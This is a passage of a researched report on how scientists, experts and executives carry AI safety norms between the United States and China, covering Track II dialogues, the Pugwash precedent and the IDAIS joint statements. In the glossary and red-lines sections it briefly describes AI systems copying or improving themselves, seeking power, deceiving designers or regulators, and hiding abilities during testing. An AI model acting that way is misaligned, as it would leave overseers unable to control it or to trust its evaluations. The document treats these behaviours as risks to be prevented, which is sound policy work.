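# Scientists, executives and investors as channels for AI safety between the United States and China

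## Who crosses the divide, and what it means to carry a safety norm

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence and compete hard over it. American developers released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private companies build most of the leading models, so they are the first to decide how to test a new model and whether to release it, even where a government can overrule them.

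An AI model that helps someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers can do so from anywhere, so the United States and China each have a stake in how carefully the other's companies work. The two governments have rarely discussed these dangers. Their officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that a summit in May 2026 led to new talks, with few details. The first session took place only that September. Between the Geneva meeting and the new talks, most of the conversation about AI safety between the two countries took place through private individuals.

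Michael Tushman, who studied communication in industrial laboratories in the 1970s, used the term "boundary spanners" for the few staff who talked often with outsiders and were also listened to by their colleagues, so that outside knowledge reached everyone else through them. Here the term means a person with standing and contacts in two separate communities who passes information and ideas between them. Standing matters as much as contacts, because a professor in Beijing with many American friends but no influence at home can learn a lot without changing anything there.

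Four kinds of people do most of the crossing in AI:

- **Policy experts**, many of them former officials, meet their counterparts behind closed doors. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, spoke to DefenseScoop (2024) about one such meeting in Thailand.
- **Scientists** compare views of what the technology may do, and sometimes put their names to a joint statement, a text on AI risk that binds no government or company.
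- **Returnees** are Chinese-born researchers and founders who studied or worked abroad and moved back to China.
- **Executives and investors** deal with firms in both countries, and can change what a company does by their own decision.

Scientists, executives and investors are overlapping groups. Leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice in 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, among the participants.

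Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. Track I means talks between governments, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track II includes only private experts and former officials. Think tanks and universities host many of the Track II meetings, and governments sometimes use them to float an idea with little risk, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Track II participants speak for themselves, though they may have close professional ties to their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants to have closer ties on average than Americans. Those ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, but may also mean that what they hear reaches higher levels of government.

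Scientists, executives and investors might carry safety norms between the United States and China. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how AI should be developed or used to prevent serious harm, such as the expectation that a company will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

### Two theories of how such people matter

Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how people without formal power can shape what states do. One starts from knowledge. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise in world politics, described the "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

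1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound;
4. a common policy project.

A minister facing a hole in the ozone layer or a new class of weapon often cannot tell what the national interest is, because it depends on physical or social processes the minister does not understand. The minister therefore asks experts, whose explanations shape how the state defines its interests. Their influence lasts if they gain posts in ministries and international bodies. Officials in one state may then persuade officials in another.

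Haas argued, however, that how far a state follows its experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power between states. He drew on John Ikenberry's study of economists planning the postwar economic order, whose agreement counted only in areas removed from the "political whirl". Artificial intelligence in 2026, by contrast, is intensely political. The theory has also been tested least on executives and investors, because most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, as Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

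The other account starts from ideas of right conduct. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes three stages in its life. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some states to adopt it. The paper's model case is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for the neutrality of medics and the wounded. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they have to name and frame the issue in a way that others take up. In the second stage the norm "cascades", as other states adopt it to conform, to gain legitimacy or to raise their leaders' self-esteem. In the third, which many norms never reach, it becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it.

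Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively place the tipping point between the first two stages at about a third of all states. Twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, after more than eighty years of campaigning, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Counting states is of little help with advanced AI, because two countries build most of the notable models. Their other condition, the support of "critical" states, fits better. A state is critical if the norm fails in its purpose without it. The ban on land mines could spread without states that neither made nor used mines, but the support of France and Britain, which produced them, mattered a great deal. Both the United States and China are critical to an AI safety norm in this sense.

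Finnemore and Sikkink also offered a way to detect a norm even when a state does not follow it. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm, because without one there would have been nothing to justify. They measured a norm's strength separately from any change in behaviour so that researchers could ask whether the norm had caused the change.

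### The Pugwash scientists and missile defence

The best-studied case of scientists carrying an idea between rival powers comes from the Cold War. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for about thirty scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash Conferences have continued since. When they began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy face to face, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The study tests each step in the claims for the conferences' influence.

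American scientists had come to worry about anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They argued that these defences were dangerous, even though they looked harmless, for two reasons. First, if one side builds a defence, the other side's cheapest response is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, which speeds up the arms race. Second, if both sides have defences, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis, because the attacker would destroy much of the enemy's force on the ground and its own defence would face only a weakened retaliation.

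Soviet scientists did not accept this at first. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued for Soviet defences at the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists pressed the case in conversation with Soviet colleagues that year and proposed a treaty to limit the systems. Rani found that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, a change that two Americans who knew him attributed to further informal meetings in between. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter in which Soviet scientists later said their senior physicists were persuaded in the late 1960s, so the change probably took years and required convincing more than one person.

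The argument then had to reach the Soviet leadership. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had personal and institutional links to decision-makers, including the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The government also watched the meetings closely, partly because it had hoped to use them for propaganda. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official openly disagreed about limiting missile defence at a conference, and political leaders noticed. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

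In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, has made the fullest case for the scientists' influence. In *Unarmed Forces*, he argued that transnational groups of scientists and physicians shifted Soviet policy on arms control, contrary to the common view that their influence was negligible. For missile defence, he based his argument on the scientists' prestige, their access and the timing, since Soviet leaders came to understand the case against defences in the years when their own scientists were making it. He also found supporting evidence in Millionshchikov's papers, a 1972 draft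 report to the presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that credits Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. The report deserves less weight because it is a participant's assessment of his own work.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) focuses on the American strategists, economists and physicists who developed the theory of arms control at home and persuaded their own government, which then chose their ideas as its basis for negotiating. Its conclusion, as quoted in the reading notes *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), lists ten achievements of this community. Passing the ideas to the Soviet Union comes last, after helping to persuade Congress and researching ways to verify an agreement. On this account, the ideas that reached the Soviet Union mattered because the US government already supported them.

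Both leave room for other causes. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) listed rough equality in nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and the Soviet memory of the Second World War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the treaty's makers pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once.

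Rani rated the evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds as strong, but the evidence that they then persuaded their government as weak. Almost no record survives of the advice Soviet leaders received. The leaders may have used the American reasoning only to make negotiation easier, and they could have heard it from American officials without the scientists' help. They may also have concluded that the technology did not work, in which case they lost little by giving it up. Rani thinks this last explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's.

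Evangelista has been cautious about applying the Soviet lesson to China. His 2023 comparison concerned nuclear weapons, but two of its points also apply to AI. Americans and Chinese have far more contact than Americans and Soviets did, so a meeting of scientists is less special. He also left open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

### Five stages from a meeting to a commitment

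The missile defence case can be broken into stages, each of which needs its own evidence. AI complicates this because a norm may take hold inside a company before any government acts on it.

| Stage | In the missile defence case | Evidence needed for an AI safety norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Pugwash meetings from 1957 | Dated meetings with participants from both countries |
| Shared vocabulary | Soviet scientists adopt the argument that defences are destabilising | The same terms, used in the same sense on both sides, including before audiences at home |
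| Signed text | No central role; the scientists argued in private | A published text with named signatories from both countries |
| Domestic rule or company practice | Soviet leaders accept limits as their own negotiating position | A rule or company procedure, a traceable link to the earlier contact, and signs that people follow it |
| Commitment between governments | The ABM Treaty of 1972 | A text that both governments adopt, preferably with a way to check compliance |

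A norm can skip a stage, as this one did. Contact also doesn't imply that anyone is carrying a norm. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended AI talks in 2026 because they show Washington what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. The two sides can meet for that reason without agreeing about safety.

The fourth stage is the hardest to prove, because two countries can arrive at the same rule separately. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. High-level concern about AI then rose in both the United States and China, and nobody had to carry it from one to the other. To credit a boundary spanner with a Chinese regulation or a company's testing policy, one would want evidence that a drafter attended the meetings or that distinctive wording appeared there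 first.

A signature on a joint statement is evidence only of the third stage. It shows what a person was willing to say in public, usually not on behalf of a ministry or firm. It may not even show that the person was persuaded. Guest and colleagues sensibly advise organisers to invite people who are already keen to work with others on AI safety, since this makes for a productive meeting, but many signatories may therefore have agreed before they arrived. Even a treaty can leave conduct largely unchanged. Rani judges that by 1972 neither superpower had near-term plans for the kind of nationwide missile shield that the ABM Treaty forbade.

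## Policy dialogues between former officials and experts

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, one of the earliest unofficial channels on AI between the two countries. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count fourteen rounds by June 2026. The participants mainly discuss how armed forces use AI. This is a narrower subject than AI safety, but both involve the fear that a machine will do something terrible that nobody decided on.

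Members of both teams described the dialogue's history at a public webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced it to a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019, where experts from many countries discussed how to govern AI. Brookings then suggested a US-China dialogue to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS.

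Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. Talk of an AI arms race was growing in Washington and Beijing, but the two governments hardly communicated about it, so each might misread what the other was building. He also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread to other countries, and he hoped AI norms could spread the same way.

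### Who takes part and how a round works

Several of the Americans have served in government, including Ryan Hass, R. David Edelman and Colin Kahl, who led the US team at the time of the webinar and had been the Pentagon's top policy official under President Joe Biden. The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than twenty experts who also meet among themselves, so what the team hears can reach people who did not attend. Two private donors, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, fund the dialogue, according to Brookings' April 2024 essay *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

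The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. For the first few years they published nothing about the dialogue, which Meserole believes reduced the pressure. They also left time for dinners and side conversations, and the relationships formed there helped when the meetings moved online.

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how each understood a topic. Meserole found the most useful memos were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners think the Chinese military does not know how its AI can fail, they will expect it to field unsafe systems quickly. They may then skip their own safeguards to keep up, and Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the failures removes one argument for rushing. Meserole thinks the memos helped answer people who wanted to field military AI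 before it was ready, though he named no programme that changed as a result.

The teams also work through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote hers without revealing whether the country involved was China or the United States. Her scenarios covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and the use of AI near nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. At a later in-person meeting, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep a human in the loop.

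Ideas from these dialogues reach governments through the participants' own contacts. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Hass, Edelman said officials might listen because they have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders to work out options. They also keep "total deniability" if an idea proves embarrassing, because no government proposed it.

Governments also bring ideas to Track II meetings. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that her side used Track II meetings to suggest ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks. It then negotiated these details through formal channels, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks in 2023.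 Beran's account is unusually clear evidence that a Track II meeting can serve a government's purpose, but in this case the ideas came from officials.

### Definitions, understandings and a paper on misuse

The teams found early on that they used the same words to mean different things, so they decided to write parallel glossaries, one by each side's experts. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out in August 2024, and its editors added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The experts drew on government documents where they could, but their definitions are not official. The two sides proposed twenty terms for the second batch at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

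Some of the American entries define AI safety terms. "Loss of control" is a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the system's ability to deceive people or copy itself. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

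The glossary's two parallel lists do not amount to a shared vocabulary. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, said the experts discussing "meaningful human control" also wanted to learn why their definitions differed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary a modest contribution that does not harmonise policy but helps two regulatory systems communicate accurately.

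The experts came closer together on the use of weapons. By April 2024, Brookings reported, they agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. These were understandings between private experts. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public documents from China.

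The two teams also disagreed about how capable AI would become. Hass had found the Chinese participants more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses all human abilities. Lu said in January 2025 that the current technical path would not lead to it, but Xiao described a fierce debate on the question within China. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than the definition, because a leader who trusts a system enough may let it make strategic decisions, whatever experts call it.

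In 2026 members of both teams published Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, on the danger that terrorists, criminals or lone individuals will misuse AI. Kahl had raised the subject at a round of the dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings developed it into an essay, and one American and two Chinese participants wrote replies. Chan proposed that the two governments:

1. coordinate safety guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so that a malicious user cannot simply switch to the more permissive country's models;
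2. share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as their methods and examples of their prompts;
3. set up emergency lines, so that each can quickly find out whether an attack that seems to come from the other really did.

Edelman described the dialogue as resting on "mutual interest" without mutual trust, which helps to explain the choice of subject. Neither government has to limit its own AI to keep dangerous abilities from a terrorist group, as Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, pointed out. Qi Haotian, the other Chinese author, wanted to start with small steps, such as both countries adopting similar limits in parallel on how AI answers chemical and biological questions. He also insisted that safety measures leave room for economic development.

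Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings was less sure that interest would be enough. Laboratories and computers are much harder to find and inspect than nuclear facilities, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons. He supported Chan's measures but thought they would probably work only if the major powers acted with a shared purpose. Chan's third proposal also has a practical weakness. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the existing crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

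### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The American account of the meeting mentioned addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving AI safety, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

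The two delegations had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that diplomats from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the technology and planning agencies. They treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but the Chinese diplomats were more interested in getting export controls lifted. An essay in China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, describes a pattern in which talks on the common risks of AI stall over American restrictions and sanctions.

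Participants and observers have judged the Geneva meeting harshly. Hass called it "shambolic" and said the diplomats had not prepared an agreed agenda. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for each government to send senior officials together with real technical experts next time. Zheng attributed the lack of results to different views of the threat, different policies and the change of government in Washington. Sun Chenghao of CISS was more positive and wrote that the meeting made AI a standing item in official talks, although the Biden administration held only one such meeting.

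Some writers give Track II part of the credit for the Geneva meeting. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped to lay the groundwork, and another essay in China-US Focus makes a similar claim for Track II in general. The dialogue may have made the meeting easier to propose. But while its members had learned to exchange memos and compare definitions before they talked, the officials did not even manage to align their agendas. Accounts of the meeting differ on its subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it focused on military uses of AI, whereas Sun lists technological risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern.

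Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on a specific limit to what AI may do.

### Did the dialogue prepare the nuclear statement?

People close to these talks believe they helped bring about the presidents' agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions. Kahl said that such control had emerged as a point of agreement in the dialogue, and that its members were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, credited the glossary. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue".

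The dates are consistent with Kahl's account, since Brookings published the experts' understanding in April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting. Forrest's version fits less well, because the glossary appeared four months after that essay and its American half has no entry on nuclear decisions.

Both texts refer to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the experts added that humans must be responsible for that decision. The close wording proves little, because almost anyone stating the principle in one sentence would choose similar words.

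The overlap of people weakens the claim on the American side. The US government committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, while Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief, and he took over the Track II team after leaving office. Washington did not need the dialogue to adopt the principle, so at most the dialogue helped to persuade Beijing. Adler made a similar point about missile defence.

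Beijing could also have heard the idea directly from American officials. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the American commitment. The US and Chinese governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control that year, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety.

Or the principle may have been easy to accept. Zheng called the agreement "largely symbolic", and it included no way to check compliance. It also leaves plenty of room for AI, because a leader can promise that a human will make the final decision while software sorts the warnings that human relies on. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two sides to break these systems down into steps and identify the risks of each.

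On this evidence, the dialogue probably made the statement easier to reach. Chinese experts with links to the government had discussed the principle for years and found that they could accept it. Shanahan's "only" is too strong, because neither he nor the other participants have shown how the idea got from the meetings to Xi, and it could have reached him in other ways. Rani found the same gap in the record of the Pugwash scientists and the Soviet leadership.

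### Other formats and how many there are

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader Track II dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, covered chips, AI and wireless networks, and included people from insurance, private equity and industry associations. Xiao was also on the Chinese team. The group negotiates a common text for both governments, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams usually present their views side by side.

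In that text, the participants recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. The two countries should also work towards compatible ways of testing models, which the participants thought more realistic than a single standard. They called for a dialogue between leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control, protected from changes in the wider relationship. They also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can endorse "AI safety" with different dangers in mind.

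The Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue, whose third round took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before Xi's state visit to Washington. Representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda included AI, political trust and trade. Participants in such a meeting can present ideas directly to officials, but the officials may speak less freely than a professor would.

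Kimmel reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, including Western countries other than the United States. Such totals can mislead. Concordia's own report from May 2024 found eight AI-focused dialogues since 2022, combining Track 1.5 and Track II, but only two concentrated on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. One of the two was the scientists' series IDAIS. Concordia put the number of US-China dialogues on all subjects at forty or more.

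### Talks that lead to more talks

Hass has heard doubts about Track II both in government and since leaving it. The dialogues' own 2025 consensus text gives sceptics some grounds for doubt, because it recommends keeping or increasing the number of Track II talks and suggests starting a separate one on commercial AI. Kimmel adds that governments may have reasons to hold official talks and do nothing, such as lengthening the list of results from a summit, looking responsible or delaying binding rules. Unofficial talks could serve the same purposes.

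Edelman said that Track II can never claim better access than official diplomats have, but that it may produce ideas the diplomats would not have had time to develop. Hass argued that progress is "very jagged", with several fruitless meetings and then a sudden advance. His description matches the history of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue fairly well, but it is hard to disprove, because any fruitless round can count as preparation for the next. Xiao conceded in 2025 that political tension had limited what the dialogue achieved and that new sanctions made meetings harder.

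The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has lasted, while many official channels between the two countries have not. China suspended several, including talks on climate change, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from earlier cases that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and has practical or strategic value for both. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has had a single subject and met about twice a year. According to an essay in China-US Focus, the most productive talks on military AI will probably stay in Track II, since a formal treaty is unlikely soon.

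To affect policy, even long-running dialogues need governments that can act on what the experts tell them. Asia Society warns that even an endorsement by both leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in Track II talks on economics, told NPR that such talks can gain time and lay the groundwork but cannot replace political leadership. Speaking at Brookings in October 2026, Chan also stressed the need for official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him on the importance of a "green light from the top in China".

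Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought the topics were valuable. The former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly all the topics. The survey is only suggestive because it had thirteen respondents, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

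A more basic limit is who attends. Concordia found in 2024 that participants in the AI dialogues were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from industry. Another essay in China-US Focus argues that this pulls the talks towards geopolitics and away from the technical side of AI safety. This matters more for a norm about testing new models, which companies have to carry out, than for a rule about nuclear weapons, which governments control. The digital economy group also recommended bringing AI companies into such dialogues, but its own list of eight Americans and sixteen Chinese in October 2025 included nobody from a company that builds frontier models.

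## Scientists' meetings and joint statements

Computer scientists have their own channel between China and the West, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 to discuss the dangers of frontier models, and published a joint statement after every meeting.

### How the dialogues work

Four scientists convened the first meeting, which was organised by FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The scientists wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks among Chinese and Western experts,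 inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the dialogues, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run them since. The Forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It finds a partner for each meeting, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in Beijing or the Berggruen Institute in Venice. It also keeps in touch with the Chinese scientists between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide took a delegation to see Yao and his colleagues at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign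 the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The meetings are small and last two to four days. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day comparing research plans and possible regulations, and ended it by agreeing on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Later meetings followed much the same order. In Venice that September, participants drafted a statement and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London they spent three days drafting and signing.

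These presentations have given the scientists better access in China than in the United States. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The best-known politician at the Venice dialogue was Mary Robinson, who had left office as president of Ireland in 1997. No IDAIS dialogue has taken place in the United States.

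The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 shows that these gatherings can give scientists access to senior Chinese officials. During the meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the participants, met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen is one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo. Yao joined them, and Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that summer's World AI Conference, Hinton probably raised the loss of human control over AI. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms, so the officials' responses are not publicly known.

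### Oxford, 2023: registration and shutdown

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The 19 signatories of its joint statement warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text in English and Chinese.

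The scientists recommended mandatory registration of models above some level of capability, including copies of open-source ones, so that governments would know who was building powerful models. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and require independent audits of developers. They also proposed red lines, without yet naming any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

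The Chinese version is slightly firmer than the English. The English version states that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese uses "will". In the English, developers "should" satisfy regulators before deploying their most advanced systems. In the Chinese they "must", and the stated purpose is to obtain the regulators' approval. These differences may only reflect a translator's choices, but they count against the suspicion that the Chinese signatories took a softer line for readers at home.

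### Beijing, 2024: five red lines

Five months later the group filled in the list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits, which the signatories described as a start and expected to extend:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems as capable as itself, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
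2. **Power seeking.** It must not act to gain undue power or influence.
3. **Weapons.** It must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** It must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

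The other lines depend on the line on deception. A regulator can find out whether a model can help with a weapon only by testing it, and the test is worthless if the model can hide its abilities.

Most of these lines concern what a system *can* do, whether or not it ever does it. They are therefore stricter than a ban on harmful behaviour, because a developer would have to stop at a model that could run a destructive cyberattack even if nobody had asked it to. They are also harder to check, because a tester may fail to draw out an ability that the model has. The signatories put the burden on developers to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that a model would not cross a line.

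They also suggested enforcing the global standard by tying each country's access to world markets to an international audit of its rules. Importers similarly refuse food from countries with poor hygiene inspections. The plan would require the United States and China to accept foreign auditors' judgement of their own regulators, which neither has shown any sign of doing.

### Venice, 2024: thresholds, safety cases and verification

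The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is longer and focuses more on institutions. Its signatories asked countries to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and made three proposals.

The first was emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents. The authorities would meet in an international body and agree on minimum measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", warning signs that set off an agreed response.

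They also proposed a safety assurance framework for applying the Beijing red lines. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model that crossed one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Engineers already write safety cases in other fields where failure can kill people. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it, and the developer would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

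The last proposal was for research on verification. If the United States and China agree to limit dangerous models, each will want to know that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its models for inspection. The signatories therefore wanted methods that let an outsider confirm a developer's test results without learning its secrets. Later methods might let one country check another's claims about its large training runs, using audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had allowed rival states to make specific agreements before.

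The Venice scientists weakened some earlier demands. They no longer asked developers for a third of their research budgets, and instead proposed international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. They also dropped the word "existential", although they still warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

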